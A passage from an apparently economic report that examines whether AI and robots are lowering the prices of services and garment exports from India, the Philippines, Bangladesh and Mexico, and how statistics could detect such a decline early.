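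The official figures are also too rough to reveal an effect of 3 or 4%. Only 2,363 of the 7,569 companies in the survey replied. They account for about 89% of exports, and the Reserve Bank of India estimates the rest. The bank's balance-of-payments statistics show software exports growing by 12.8% in the same year, to $203.7 billion. The two official growth rates differ by 4.6 percentage points, which is more than the reduction any of these brokers attributes to AI.

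### One smaller bill, three different events

Revenue deflation alone does not show whether the price or the quantity fell. Suppose a client pays an Indian firm $3,000 a month for 100 hours of system maintenance at $30 an hour, and a year later pays $2,250. The table shows three ways this could happen, with the starting values set to 100.

| What happened | Price of finished work | Finished work sold | Hours worked | Revenue per hour |
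|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI lets the team do the job in 75 hours, and the client pays by the hour | 75 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| The client does a quarter of the work itself, with AI | 100 | 75 | 75 | 100 |
| The client threatens to switch and gets a lower hourly rate | 75 | 100 | 100 | 75 |

An analyst would record revenue deflation of 25% in all three cases. The first is a fall in price and the second a fall in volume, but a company that tracks only its hours and hourly rates can't tell them apart, because both leave it with 25% fewer hours at the old rate. The country's net barter terms of trade fall in the first case but not in the second. The third case reduces the return to an hour of work the most, because the single factoral terms of trade fall by 25% along with the price.

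All three seem to be happening in India. Persistent's clients want a lower price for the same work, which fits the first case if AI provides the savings and the third if it doesn't. Industry executives told Reuters that they are also losing some work because customers use AI to move tasks in-house. Mohit Joshi, who runs Tech Mahindra, said some rivals promise clients productivity gains of 70 to 80% over five to seven years and guarantee their prices even though chips are getting more expensive. If these are gains in output per hour and clients get the full benefit, the price of finished work will fall by 7 to 11% a year. A firm that promises the gains but doesn't achieve them will have to accept less for each hour of work.

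The loss to India as a whole is still modest. ING estimates that software services exports equal about 5.2% of GDP, so a 3.5% fall in their price would cost India about 0.2% of GDP a year at unchanged volumes. The loss would be smaller if part of the revenue deflation is a fall in volume that frees workers to do something else, provided they find other work.

### Renewals, fees for results and a weaker rupee

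How fast the price of outsourced work appears to fall depends partly on how often contracts are renewed. If every client got the 25 to 30% cut that Persistent's clients want, a revenue loss of 3 to 4% a year would mean that firms were repricing about an eighth of their business each year, with the rest still at the old price.

Suppose clients get a single 27.5% price cut when each contract comes up for renewal. With five-year contracts, revenue falls by 5.5% of its original level each year for five years. With three-year contracts, it falls by about 9.2% of its original level each year for three years. The total loss is 27.5% either way. If AI keeps improving and clients get another 27.5% off at every renewal, the price keeps falling, by an average of 6.2% a year with five-year contracts and 10.2% with three-year contracts.

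Contracts are getting shorter because nobody is sure what AI will be able to do, according to Reuters. Some clients also reopen contracts before they are due for renewal because AI reduces the time and staff the work requires (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle*). A rise in revenue deflation may therefore mean only that the same price cut is arriving sooner. Nomura's expected easing would fit a single round of cuts that is nearly over, while Kotak's steady rate until 2028 would fit either a slow single round or repeated rounds. Investors seem to fear repeated cuts or thinner profits. The Nifty IT index of Indian technology shares fell by a fifth in 2026 up to August, which a single year's loss of 3 or 4% of revenue would hardly explain.

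Fees tied to results make the price harder to see. Malik (2026), in *Indian IT firms see uptick in outcome-based deals driven by AI*, describes a growing move away from hourly and fixed-price contracts. At Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT firm, about 80% of the contracts in finance, human resources and other business services now depend on results, which is double the share in late 2023, Ishwarbharath and colleagues report. They describe two such contracts:

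- Cognizant and Daimler Truck agreed in February 2026 to share the savings from AI. If AI cut the cost of a $100 job by $40 and the two sides split the saving equally, the client would pay $80. The price would be down 20%, but if hours fell by 40%, revenue per hour would be up by a third, before the cost of the AI.
- HCLTech agreed in June 2025 to manage cloud computing for the German utility E.ON and receive nothing for the first year. Payments from the second year depend on efficiency gains and business results. A price index that divides payments by work done would drop to zero and then jump.

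The exchange rate matters because Indian firms pay most of their staff in rupees but send 72.6% of their software bills in dollars. Between 2024-25 and 2025-26 the rupee's average value fell by about 4%, from about 84.6 to 88.3 rupees per dollar. An hour billed at $25 therefore brought in about 2,210 rupees instead of 2,115. A firm could have cut its price to $23.95 and still received 2,115 rupees, enough to pay the same salaries. Its accounts in rupees would show no price cut, but India could buy about 4% fewer imports with the dollars earned from that hour.

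Revenue at the ten largest listed IT companies grew by about 8% in rupees but only 3.6% in dollars, according to Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026). The dollar figure is more relevant to what exports can buy abroad, but exchange rates can distort it too. About 16% of software exports are billed in euros and pounds, so a 10% rise in those currencies against the dollar would add roughly 1.6% to dollar revenue without any change in what European clients pay.

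### Where the work went

The ten listed companies grew much more slowly than India's software exports. Their combined sales fell from 71.9% of those exports in the year to March 2018 to 45.8% in 2025-26, the lowest share in 20 years. AI cannot have started this decline, which was under way before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

Business Standard suggests that multinationals' own offices in India, known as global capability centers, took over work that would otherwise have gone to the IT companies. Smaller Indian rivals also gained. In April to June 2026, revenue rose by 16% at Persistent and by about a third at Coforge, while TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech grew by 1 to 3%. Sales at these four giants are therefore weak partly because work moved to other firms in India, and India's exports don't fall when Coforge wins a contract from Wipro. But new demand is also somewhat weak. Business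 Standard's *Large TCVs mask weakness in small deals at leading Indian IT companies* (2026) reports that large contracts keep up the total value of deals while clients order fewer small projects, partly because of price pressure from AI.

The move to capability centers makes export revenue an even poorer guide to prices. These centers usually charge their parent companies cost plus a small margin rather than a price negotiated with a client. If AI lets a center do the same work with fewer people, it bills less, which looks much like a fall in volume in trade statistics.

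It is uncertain whether multinationals will keep hiring in India. AI coding assistants could increase hiring there by helping engineers understand code and documents written by colleagues at headquarters. They could also reduce it if companies mostly send well-defined programming tasks offshore, the kind AI does best.

The best test so far is *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), by Lindsey Raymond of MIT and Eleanor Dillon of Microsoft. It covers 5,414 multinational firms that stored their code on GitHub, a Microsoft platform, when GitHub launched its AI assistant Copilot for companies in January 2023. Firms that adopt AI early tend to be growing faster already, so simply comparing them with other firms would mislead. Raymond and Dillon instead used the date of each firm's contract review with GitHub, which followed a schedule that predated Copilot. A review makes it easier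 to buy a new tool because the lawyers and purchasing staff are already meeting. A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than a firm still waiting for its review.

Hiring of technical workers was 7.6% lower at the reviewed firms after a year. Only some of these firms had adopted Copilot because of the review, so the implied effect of adoption itself is larger, a fall of about 29% in quarterly hiring, though the margin of error includes zero. The decline was concentrated among junior people in jobs that are mostly coding. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced ones did not change detectably. Layoffs did not increase.

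For 4,509 of these firms that had staff in India, Raymond and Dillon compared hiring there with hiring in the firm's home country. Four quarters after the review, hiring was about 6% lower in India and 3% lower at home. They found no sign of a shift toward India, but the estimate for India is too imprecise to rule out a large shift of jobs in either direction. Its standard error is 0.189 on a logarithmic scale, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 35% to a rise of 36%. A 6% fall would be statistically significant only with about 40 times as much data.

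The study also ends in June 2025, when Copilot mostly completed lines of code and answered questions, whereas current agents carry out whole programming tasks. The study's clearest lesson for India is about entry-level jobs. V. Balakrishnan, a former finance chief of Infosys, told Reuters that Indian firms no longer need large numbers of beginners because coding agents do the basic work. Beginners' hours were the cheapest the industry sold, so if firms stop selling them, the average price of an Indian engineer's hour rises even if no firm raises its prices.

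### Call centers in the Philippines

Outsourcing accounts for 7 to 11% of the Philippines' GDP and at least 1.3 million jobs, according to the figures Betai and Chen use. The country is more exposed than India to the simplest outsourced work, customer calls and routine processing.

The World Bank economists Bjurman Bergman and Wang (2025), in *Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor*, interviewed people at 40 firms that export digital services from the Philippines and Uzbekistan, along with 20 workers and 15 officials and other experts. Most saw AI as a help in their work rather than a rival. Firms said that job losses were still modest and mainly affected junior and low-skilled workers. In some economies, however, job advertisements for digital services have not recovered from the drop that followed ChatGPT's release.

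Managers have good reason to sound confident when their clients may be listening, so the interviews are weak evidence that prices are holding steady. Bjurman Bergman and Wang expect call centers to lose more than software firms, at least at first, because call centers rarely have the staff to build AI products and those products compete directly with their services.

India's back-office exports are a useful comparison because they cover much the same work. They have been flat, perhaps because prices fell while calls increased, or because clients replaced some calls with software. Some work may even have moved from India to the Philippines, in which case the Indian figure would be a poor guide to the industry as a whole.

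A call center can also change what it sells. If it installs an AI agent that answers half the calls, and charges its client for each problem solved instead of each hour on the phone, its revenue might stay the same while half the staff leave. To measure how the price of its service changed, a statistician would have to decide how much phone time one solved problem is equivalent to.

### Freelance work, contract by contract

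Online freelancing is a small part of services trade, but the platforms record every job. Neha Betai and Maggie Chen of George Washington University obtained data from a large platform covering January 2022 to December 2024. About 91% of its transactions cross a border, mostly between clients in countries such as the United States, Australia and Britain and workers in developing countries.

Betai and Chen scored each of more than 2,700 skills by how well AI can do it. They asked a GPT model the same question 100 times for each skill and averaged the answers. Writing, coding and translation came out near the top, and fashion modeling and firefighting near the bottom. They then compared how demand for high-scoring and low-scoring skills changed after ChatGPT's release:

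ln y(s, t) = β · after(t) · exposure(s) + skill effect(s) + week effect(t)

Here y is the number or total value of contracts for skill s in week t, after(t) is 1 once ChatGPT is available and 0 before, and exposure(s) is the score. The skill effect removes permanent differences between skills such as translation and soldering. The week effect removes anything that hits the whole platform at once, such as a recession. β measures how much more a highly exposed skill lost than a barely exposed one.

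For workers in developing countries, the number of contracts fell by 34% at the average exposure and their total value by 43%. One slide puts the fall in value at 53%, but this seems to be the same estimate in logarithms (0.82 × 0.65 = 0.53), which corresponds to a fall of about 41%. The study found no effect for workers in developed countries.

These percentages compare an average skill with an imaginary one that AI cannot do at all. Comparing real skills gives somewhat smaller numbers. A skill that scores 9 out of 10 for exposure to AI lost about 31% of its contracts relative to one that scores 3. Even this may overstate the loss, because a client who saves money on translation may spend it on a less exposed skill, which widens the gap without any further loss to translators.

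Most of the decline in total contract value came from fewer contracts. If the number of contracts fell by 34% and their total value by 43%, the average contract lost about 14% of its value, though both estimates are uncertain enough that the true figure could be close to zero. Workers who stayed on the platform got 37% fewer jobs, but each job was worth 41% more, so their total earnings fell by about 11%, which is not statistically distinguishable from no change.

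The 41% mainly reflects a change in the work being bought, not a higher price for the same work. Projects came to require more skills, and clients who kept hiring seem to have given the simple tasks to AI and paid people for the complicated ones. The gains also went to few people, since the share of jobs and earnings going to the top 1% of workers rose by 17 to 20 percentage points. Betai and Chen's data include hours worked, so a study could compare pay per hour for similar projects, which would come much closer to measuring a price.

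Earlier studies of freelancing platforms also found that the volume of work fell. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu (2025) found that postings for easily automated writing and coding jobs fell 21% relative to postings for manual work in the first eight months after ChatGPT's release. Requests for images fell 17% once image generators were available. Ole Teutloff and colleagues (2025) found that demand clearly rose for some skills and fell for others. Hasan (2026) summarizes both studies in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, which also contains the best direct testimony on prices.

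Naim Bin Hasan of Syracuse University interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. Twenty-one used AI in their work, and 16 said it was replacing freelance work. A former graphic designer said his peers used to have an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, but by the time of the interview people were charging one to three dollars.

A 60% price drop, from $5 to $2, doesn't necessarily lower hourly earnings. If AI cuts the time for a simple logo from an hour to 15 minutes, a designer with enough orders can earn $8 an hour instead of $5. But the designer needs two and a half times as many clients to earn the same total, and the platform data suggest that most designers would find fewer than that.

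Clients also use AI as a bargaining tool. A Bangladeshi woman who does search engine optimization and social media marketing said that clients offer less and tell her, "I can do this with AI, too." The price can fall this way even if the client never uses AI for the job, so the effect would not show up in data on AI purchases. In Samuelson's model, too, an exporter loses because its customer could make the product at home.

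Hasan is cautious about generalizing from this. Only three of the 30 people interviewed described price pressure directly, and the former designer blamed inexperienced freelancers first, then template websites such as Canva along with AI. The interviews show one way prices can fall, but measuring how common this is would require platform data.

### What an agent can do with a whole project

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how much freelance work AI agents can do without human help. It gives agents real paid projects and counts how often the result is judged at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a new best score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

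A simple calculation shows what this could do to freelancers. Suppose a client can let an agent try a job for c dollars, including the time to check the result, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the client hires a person at price P. Trying the agent first is cheaper on average whenever

c + (1 − p) · P < P, or P > c / p

With c = $10, it makes sense only for jobs that cost more than $400 if p = 2.5%, but for any job above $24 if p = 41.3%. If checking is laborious and c is $50, these minimums rise to $2,000 and $121.

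When a freelancer charges $100 for a job, a client who tries the agent first spends $68.70 on average. The freelancer still gets $100 whenever the agent fails, so at first the price holds and the number of orders drops by 41%. Freelancers with empty schedules then start to compete for the remaining jobs. To be hired before the client tries the agent, a freelancer would have to charge $24 or less. A fall in orders can therefore lead to a later fall in prices, and the first sign of a lasting decline might be fewer orders at unchanged prices.

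The calculation assumes that clients can recognize a bad result and accept the delay, and that agents fail at random. In practice, agents probably fail on the harder projects, and clients would hire a person for those from the start. The average price of the remaining freelance work would then rise, as it did for the workers who stayed on the platform Betai and Chen studied.

Freelancers had lost a third of their contracts by the end of 2024, ten months before the best agent could complete even one project in 40 on the index. Many clients evidently cancelled orders because a chatbot could write the text or draft the code and they could finish the rest themselves. The index therefore understates how much work clients can already replace. Data that end in 2024 also can't show what happened to prices once agents could finish four projects in ten.

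## Are machines making labor-intensive goods cheaper or moving them home?

Betai and Chen treat generative AI and robots as different kinds of automation because a chatbot can replace a translator wherever the client has an internet connection, while a machine that replaces a seamstress has to be where the cloth is, with someone nearby who can repair it. Robots can change both what a shirt or a phone costs and where firms make it. Economists have data going back to the early 1990s on industrial robots, the programmable machines that weld, handle and assemble parts.

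### What American robots did to Mexico

American firms have long sent parts to Mexico for assembly and shipped the finished goods back. Faber (2020), in *Robots and Reshoring*, compared 1,805 Mexican local labor markets between 1990 and 2015. Faber scored each market's exposure to American robots using the export industries its people worked in, the robots those industries later installed in the United States, and how much those American industries relied on Mexican imports. A town that assembled electronics scored high, while a farming town scored close to zero. Because American firms may buy robots in response to events in Mexico, Faber predicted their purchases from robot purchases in nine European countries that trade little with Mexico.

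Each additional American robot per thousand Mexican workers lowered the share of working-age Mexicans with a job by 0.58 percentage points per decade. Faber estimates that Mexico lost about 270,000 jobs in total, slightly more than one for each robot installed in the United States. All of the losses came after 2000, mostly in electronics and cars.

Faber estimates that American robots also cut export growth by about a sixth. Exports grew by about $8,200 per worker between 2004 and 2014, and would have grown by another $1,600 without the robots. This result is less secure than the one for jobs, because it disappears when small towns are given the same weight as large cities, while the job losses remain. Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019), in *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, found a much smaller effect with similar data. Their estimate implies that the robots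 installed between 2004 and 2014 cut the growth of exports per worker by only about 3%, with no effect on overall wage employment.

Both studies measure the value of exports, not their prices. That value falls when a factory loses orders, even if the price of each car radio stays the same. Some of the lost exports may also be ones that new factories in Mexico would have produced had they opened, which Faber can't separate from work that moved back to the United States.

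### Why rich countries also bought more

Bastos, Artuc and Rijkers (2020), in *Robots, Tasks, and Trade*, found that robots increase imports from poorer countries. They studied about two decades of trade between 26 rich countries and 181 others in 16 sectors. To isolate the effect of robots, they predicted each industry's robot use from the share of its work that robots can do, the country's initial income and the number of robots in the world. An industry with 10% more robots per hour worked imported 6.1% more from poorer countries and exported 11.8% more to them. Most of the extra imports were parts and components.

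Suppose an American factory makes 100 machines a year and buys $5,000 of foreign work for each, $2,000 for assembly and $3,000 for parts. Robots take over half the assembly, so the factory buys $4,000 per machine. If cheaper production raises sales by 10%, its imports fall from $500,000 to $440,000. If sales rise by 30%, its imports grow to $520,000. The break-even point is 25%. A country that mostly does assembly can lose even when total imports from poorer countries rise, because the gain goes to the countries that make the parts.

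The studies need not contradict each other, because Faber compares places within one country that specialized in assembly, while Bastos and colleagues average over many countries and industries. Faber also notes that an earlier version of Bastos and colleagues' result did not hold when the United States was considered alone.

Bastos and colleagues put their estimates into a model of the world economy, in which wages in poorer countries tend to rise as robots in rich countries get cheaper. But they assume that robots can't make textiles, so the result doesn't apply to a garment exporter once robots can sew.

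### Why cloth is harder than steel

Sewing is harder to automate than welding a car door because the door keeps its shape, while cloth stretches, folds and slips. Two layers under a needle can drift apart within a few stitches, and a person corrects for this by feel, many times a second. Cutting is easier to automate because the cloth lies flat, and Cheng (2025), in *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies*, reports that competitive garment factories are beginning to need AI-guided cutting systems.

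Footwear was an early test. Faber recounts that Adidas built two "Speedfactories", in Germany and the United States, to make 500,000 pairs of shoes a year with mainly robots and about 160 workers, compared with more than 1,000 workers at a typical factory in Asia. In 2019, Adidas announced that it would close both and use some of the technology at suppliers in Asia.

AI-guided robots that learn from cameras and demonstrations can respond to cloth as it moves, and they can already fold laundry. Sewing a seam accurately at factory speed is harder, and it is uncertain how well or how soon they will do it. In December 2025, Cheng thought it was too early for concrete evidence of AI's effect on manufacturing.

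The cost such a robot would have to reach is easier to estimate. Bastos and colleagues assume that an industrial robot costs $125,000 and rents for a tenth of its price a year. Installation adds 40 to 150%, according to an estimate that Faber cites, so the yearly cost is roughly $17,500 to $31,250. In Cheng's example, a garment worker in a developing country earns $3 a day, or about $900 a year. According to *Beyond Jobless Growth* (Razzaque, Islam and colleagues, 2026), $1 million of garment exports takes just under 90 workers in Bangladesh, so each worker makes about $11,100 of garments a year.

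Making goods with robots in the United States saves import duties as well as wages. The average American tariff on clothing rose from 14.7% in January 2025 to 35.1% that December, according to Shenglu Fashion's *Tariffs Impact U.S. Apparel Sourcing and Trade Beyond Just Price* (2026).

| Where the robot sews | Saving per worker replaced, per year | Workers one robot must replace to pay for itself |
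|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | $900 | 19 to 35 |
| United States, 14.7% tariff | $2,530 | 7 to 12 |
| United States, 35.1% tariff | $4,800 | 4 to 7 |

A robot that sews as fast as a person and never stops does the work of about three people working ten-hour days. It would not quite pay for itself even with the higher tariff, but at half the cost it usually would. The calculation leaves out electricity, repairs and supervision, which favor Bangladesh, and shipping, which favors the United States. If garment workers earn $6 a day, the last row becomes about 3 to 5. The tariff matters more than the wage, so trade policy may determine whether sewing moves to rich countries.

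Robots in Bangladeshi factories could lower the price of garments by no more than the share that goes to wages. At $3 a day, 90 workers earn $81,000 a year, or about 8% of the $1 million of garments they make. Even free robots could cut the price by only 8%, or 16% if pay is $6 a day, while the workers would lose all of their pay. Since garments are about 81% of Bangladesh's goods exports, the export price index for goods would have a one-time fall of about 7 to 13%.

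### Garment prices have followed tariffs

American import statistics give a price per square meter of cloth for each supplier. BSS, Bangladesh's national news agency, reported how these prices changed from 2015 to 2024, and Apparel Resources compared prices in January to November 2025 with those a year earlier.

| Supplier | 2015 to 2024 | January to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | +7.3% | −0.8% |
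| Vietnam | +6.6% | −0.6% |
| Indonesia | +7.4% | −3.2% |
| Cambodia | +38.3% | −6.8% |
| India | −4.6% | +1.3% |
| China | −33.8% | −10.8% |

The price of Chinese clothing fell by a third in nine years without bringing down Bangladesh's or Vietnam's. The United States also bought 27% more clothing from Bangladesh at a higher price, which by Viner's reasoning suggests stronger demand. But American consumer prices rose by roughly 32% over the same years, so a Bangladeshi garment lost almost a fifth of its value relative to what American households buy. The loss was probably smaller relative to what Bangladesh imports, and it would likely look larger in a comparison starting in 2011, when cotton was at a record price.

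In 2025 the average price of American clothing imports rose by 2%, from $3.08 to $3.14 per square meter, although most of the large suppliers cut their prices. Higher tariffs had pushed buyers away from China, the cheapest supplier, which raised the average. In early 2026 China's price dropped further, to $1.44, 21% below a year earlier, and its volume fell by 40%, according to The Financial Express (2026). Bangladesh's price was $2.95. Total American clothing imports fell by almost 12% in the first quarter, when Bangladesh overtook China as the second-largest supplier, UNB (2026) reported. A cheaper machine abroad would also cause prices and volumes to fall, but here the tariff on China explains the declines.

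Some of the clothing that the United States no longer imported went to Europe. From January to September 2025 the European Union imported 13.8% more clothing by weight at prices 5.9% lower, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Over the whole year the price of Bangladeshi garments in the EU fell 3.84%, which Hossain (2026), in *Bangladesh apparel prices drop nearly 4% in EU amid weak demand*, attributes to weak demand and competition from China and India. Those figures appear to be in euros, and the euro was about 4% stronger against the dollar in 2025 than in 2024, so the Bangladeshi price hardly changed in dollars.

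Buyers can also force prices down without any new competitor. Lu (2026) asks whether American importers will press factories to share the cost of tariffs. In July 2026 the United States set new duties of 10% for Bangladesh and 12.5% for China and Vietnam, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Asia* (2026). Suppose a shirt costs $10 at the factory and a 10% duty raises the importer's cost to $11. If the importer and the factory split the extra dollar, the importer pays $10.50 including duty, the factory gets $9.55, and the import statistics record a price fall of 4.5%. A tariff lowers factory prices in one market from a known date, whereas a machine that sews T-shirts cheaply would lower their price in every market.

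### Three times the exports, the same number of workers

Bangladesh's garment exports rose from $12.5 billion in 2010 to $40 billion in 2023, while employment stayed at about 4 million workers, according to *Beyond Jobless Growth*. Its lead author chairs Research and Policy Integration for Development (RAPID), a research institute in Dhaka that also presented the finding at an event covered in The Daily Star's *Garment exports triple in 15 years, but jobs remain stagnant*. The newsletter Under Development repeats RAPID's claim, saying that exports tripled between 2010 and 2024 with no growth in employment, and takes it as a sign that manufacturing is already failing as a way out of poverty.

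The export figures are more reliable than the job figures. RAPID also said at the event that $1 million of exports required 220 workers in 2010 and 90 in 2024. Multiplied by exports, those ratios give 2.75 million workers in 2010 and 3.6 million in 2024, an increase of about 30%. Apparel Resources reported that a census of 3,723 export factories counted only 2.78 million workers. The figure of four million looks like a round number that people repeat, so employment may have risen or fallen somewhat.

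Razzaque and colleagues attribute the flat employment largely to automation and more capital-intensive production. They say the share of women in the factories also fell because requirements became stricter after the 2013 Rana Plaza factory collapse and buyers concentrated orders on fewer, larger suppliers. Most of this happened before generative AI existed, so it is poor evidence about AI.

It is also not evidence of a price shock. If the job figures are right, exports per worker grew by about 9% a year, while the price Americans paid for Bangladeshi garments changed little. An hour of sewing therefore bought much more abroad over time, as it did in South Korea and Taiwan. However, part of each export dollar pays for imported cloth, and *Beyond Jobless Growth* doesn't measure how much of the gain reached the workers.

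Growth at that pace threatens jobs when sales stop rising. Cheng cites a forecast that Bangladesh could lose up to 60% of its garment jobs in 15 years. If exports stayed flat and exports per worker kept growing by 9% a year, the country would lose that share in about ten years, even without sewing robots. Garment exports fell about 2% in the last fiscal year, from $39.35 billion to $38.70 billion. Just Style reports that factory owners blame recent layoffs on fewer orders and tight bank credit, while unions say that orders have barely fallen and that some factories dismissed workers for organizing.

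### How near is a price shock?

Assembled electronics are probably closer to a price shock than clothing, because robots already handle rigid parts and Mexico's losses included electronics. Vietnam is therefore at risk before Bangladesh, although demand for AI hardware is supporting electronics prices for now. A price shock for sewn garments is probably at least several years away, because robots have to sew at factory speed and then get much cheaper, and firms have to build the factories. American firms were already installing robots in the 1990s, but the effect on Mexico became visible only after 2000. AI could shorten that delay, since a new model can improve robots already installed.

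The event to watch for is a large clothing brand placing a second big order for a basic garment, such as a plain T-shirt, with a factory where robots do most of the sewing, at or below Bangladeshi factories' pre-duty price. A first order could be a trial, like the Speedfactories. The comparison should exclude duty because a robot factory that is competitive only behind a 35% tariff would take American orders from Bangladesh but leave the price of Bangladeshi shirts largely unchanged in Europe, Bangladesh's main market.

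## How could a lasting decline be detected early?

Official statistics would show a fall in garment prices within weeks, but neither India's nor America's statistical offices publish a price for the software and call center work that India exports. Detecting a lasting decline early therefore requires private data on service prices, a way to distinguish the effects of AI from those of a world slump, and statistical tests that remain reliable when repeated every quarter.

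### What official prices cover

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) is the quickest official source for prices of traded goods. It published June's figures on July 17 in *U.S. Import and Export Price Indexes* (2026) and can revise them for three months. Imported clothing cost 0.4% more in June than a year earlier. BLS tracks the prices of about 11,400 specific items from some 1,900 importers and exporters, according to *Variance Estimates for Price Changes in the Import and Export Price Indexes*. Tracking specific items avoids much of the trouble with unit values.

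An index of this kind can still miss a price shock. BLS compares each item with its own earlier price. If an importer moves a T-shirt order from a factory that charges $3 a shirt to a robot factory that charges $2.50, the new shirt counts as a new item, and the index may not fall.

Changes in method can also look like changes in price. In early 2025 BLS began taking prices for 36% of imports by value from government records instead of its own survey. With the January 2026 data, it dropped 67 indexes and added 35. Because of the government shutdown, BLS withheld 864 of its 1,625 indexes for October 2025, according to its *2025 Federal Government Shutdown Impact on U.S. Import and Export Price Indexes*. BLS still publishes 22 indexes for which it collected too few prices in 2025 to meet its own guidelines. It gives no margins of error for its indexes by country, its terms-of-trade indexes or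 its services indexes.

For services, BLS prices only air fares and air freight. It also used to price education, tourism and some sea freight (BLS, *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics Measures Price Change*), but those series have ended.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) records only what Americans spend on Indian software, and divides that spending by a price index to calculate the volume. For imported telecommunications, computer and information services, it uses American producer prices, according to BEA's *Net Exports of Goods and Services*. Suppose an American bank pays an Indian firm $100 a month and later $80 for the same work, while American producer prices rise by 2%. BEA's method would then show a price rise of 2% and a fall in volume of about 22%, even though the price fell by 20% and the volume stayed the same.

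India has begun to publish price indices for services, but only for banking, securities trading, insurance, pension fund management, railways, air travel and telecoms. Other services will be added in a later phase using a survey of firms, according to the Office of the Economic Adviser's *A Brief Note on Methodology Adopted for Compilation of Wholesale Price Index*. That survey would help here only if it separated the prices firms charge foreign clients from those they charge at home. In July 2026 India's statistics ministry also started a trial monthly index of services output (MoSPI, *First Release of sub-sectoral Trial Index of Services Production (ISP)*, 2026). The index still relies on stand-in prices, according to Business Standard's *Monitoring the Services Engine* (2026), so an error in those prices would cause an error in measured output, as in the BEA example.

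UNCTAD publishes terms of trade for whole countries, but only for goods, so they leave out the digitally deliverable services that developing economies export. Those were worth $1,169 billion in 2024, according to UNCTAD's *Handbook of Statistics 2025* (2025). When a country's data are missing, UNCTAD fills in average prices for each type of product, according to Trading Economics, which repeats the World Bank's definition. If Bangladeshi shirts became cheaper while other countries' shirts did not, such an average would hide most of the fall. The OECD has more detailed unit values by country and product, but Miao and Wegner (2022) acknowledge in *Using unit value indices as proxies for international merchandise trade prices* that these can't capture better quality or a shift between products within a category.

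The figures are also published with very different delays. The dates for India come from the Office of the Economic Adviser's *Provisional Estimates of Service Producer Price Indices* (2026), and UNCTAD's come from its *Release calendar*.

| Source | What it prices | First figures |
|---|---|---|
| BLS | Goods entering and leaving the United States, air fares, air freight | Two to three weeks after the month |
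| Office of the Economic Adviser | Seven services in India | Eight weeks after the quarter |
| UNCTAD, quarterly | Traded goods | 15 weeks after the quarter |
| UNCTAD, annual | Traded goods, with terms of trade | Six and a half months after the year |

On this timetable, a fall that began in January 2027 would first enter the annual terms of trade in July 2028.

### Faster private data

The quickest private gauge of Indian services is the HSBC India Services PMI, a monthly survey that asks firms about orders, costs and prices. In February 2026 export orders grew at their fastest pace since August 2025, and firms raised their prices as costs climbed, according to Trading Economics' *India Services PMI Revised Upward*. The survey measures how widespread price changes are, not how large, and it mixes exporters with firms that serve Indian customers.

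Renewed contracts show a price cut earlier than the average price of all running contracts does. The same client is often buying the same work again, so comparing the old and new prices of each renewed contract shows the full cut at once. The average reacts slowly because only some contracts come up for renewal each year.

That cut has built up since the previous signing, so if a five-year contract renews at 20% less, its price has fallen by an average of about 4.4% a year. Economists who track house prices face the same problem, since each house sells only once in a while. They combine many pairs of sales with different starting dates to work out how much prices changed in each year. The same calculation would work for outsourcing contracts, but it would miss clients who left instead of renewing, so the share of contracts that clients renew has to be reported alongside the price.

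Freelance rates can change first because no long-term contract fixes them. The useful measure is what clients paid for finished jobs, since advertised rates include those of people nobody hires. Tracking the same workers over time would show whether their rates are falling or whether workers who charge less are joining the platform. However, freelancers mostly serve small clients, so their rates may not reflect the terms on which a bank pays for claims processing.

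Firms keep most contract renewal prices private, but a central bank that already surveys its software exporters, as India's does, could collect these prices in confidence and publish only the average.

### Holding the work constant

A price index should compare the same work at two dates. This is harder when AI takes over the easy part of the work. Suppose a call center handles 70 simple cases at $2 and 30 complicated ones at $10, so the average case brings in $4.40. The client then lets software answer 40 of the simple cases and bargains the price of the remaining simple cases down to $1. The average rises to $5.50, which looks like a 25% price increase. If the statistician keeps the original mix of 70 and 30, the average falls to $3.70, a 16% decrease.

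Over time, the fixed mix includes more work that nobody buys from people any more. A statistician therefore has to update it every year or two and treat the disappeared cases as lost volume.

When a contract switches from hourly billing to payment for results, the hourly rate has to be converted to a price per result. At $25 an hour and 0.4 hours per case, a solved case costs $10. If the new contract pays $8 per solved case, the price has fallen by 20%. For the first few months, the firm should record both hours and cases so that the two ways of billing overlap. The hours also show how the worker's hourly earnings have changed. If a case still takes 0.4 hours, an hour now earns $20. If AI has cut the time to 0.2 hours, an hour earns $40, before subtracting the cost of the AI.

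Both contracts must also define "solved" the same way, because a firm paid per case has a reason to close cases that the customer will reopen a week later. For a contract like HCLTech's with E.ON, where payments begin only in the second year, the statistician can spread the expected payments over the whole term. Four payments of $125,000 spread over five years come to $100,000 a year, so the price index does not drop to zero in the first year.

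### Separating the rate from the currency

Suppose a German client pays €22 an hour and cuts the rate to €21 when the contract is renewed, while the euro rises from $1.08 to $1.13. The dollar rate goes from $23.76 to $23.73, so a price series in dollars would show almost no change even though the client has cut the rate by 4.5%.

The remedy is to record each price in its contract currency, then convert every year's prices at the exchange rates of one base year. The resulting series changes only when the parties agree on a new contract price. A second series at current exchange rates shows what the earnings can buy, and the difference between the two is the currency effect. To measure the terms of trade, the second series must be compared with import prices at the same exchange rates, because a stronger euro also makes German machines more expensive.

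A weaker rupee lets Indian firms cut their dollar rates without cutting pay. The resulting fall in rates is real, but AI did not cause it. A weaker rupee doesn't give firms in Manila the same room to cut rates, so comparing Indian and Philippine rates can reveal the currency's effect.

### Comparing exports that AI can and can't do

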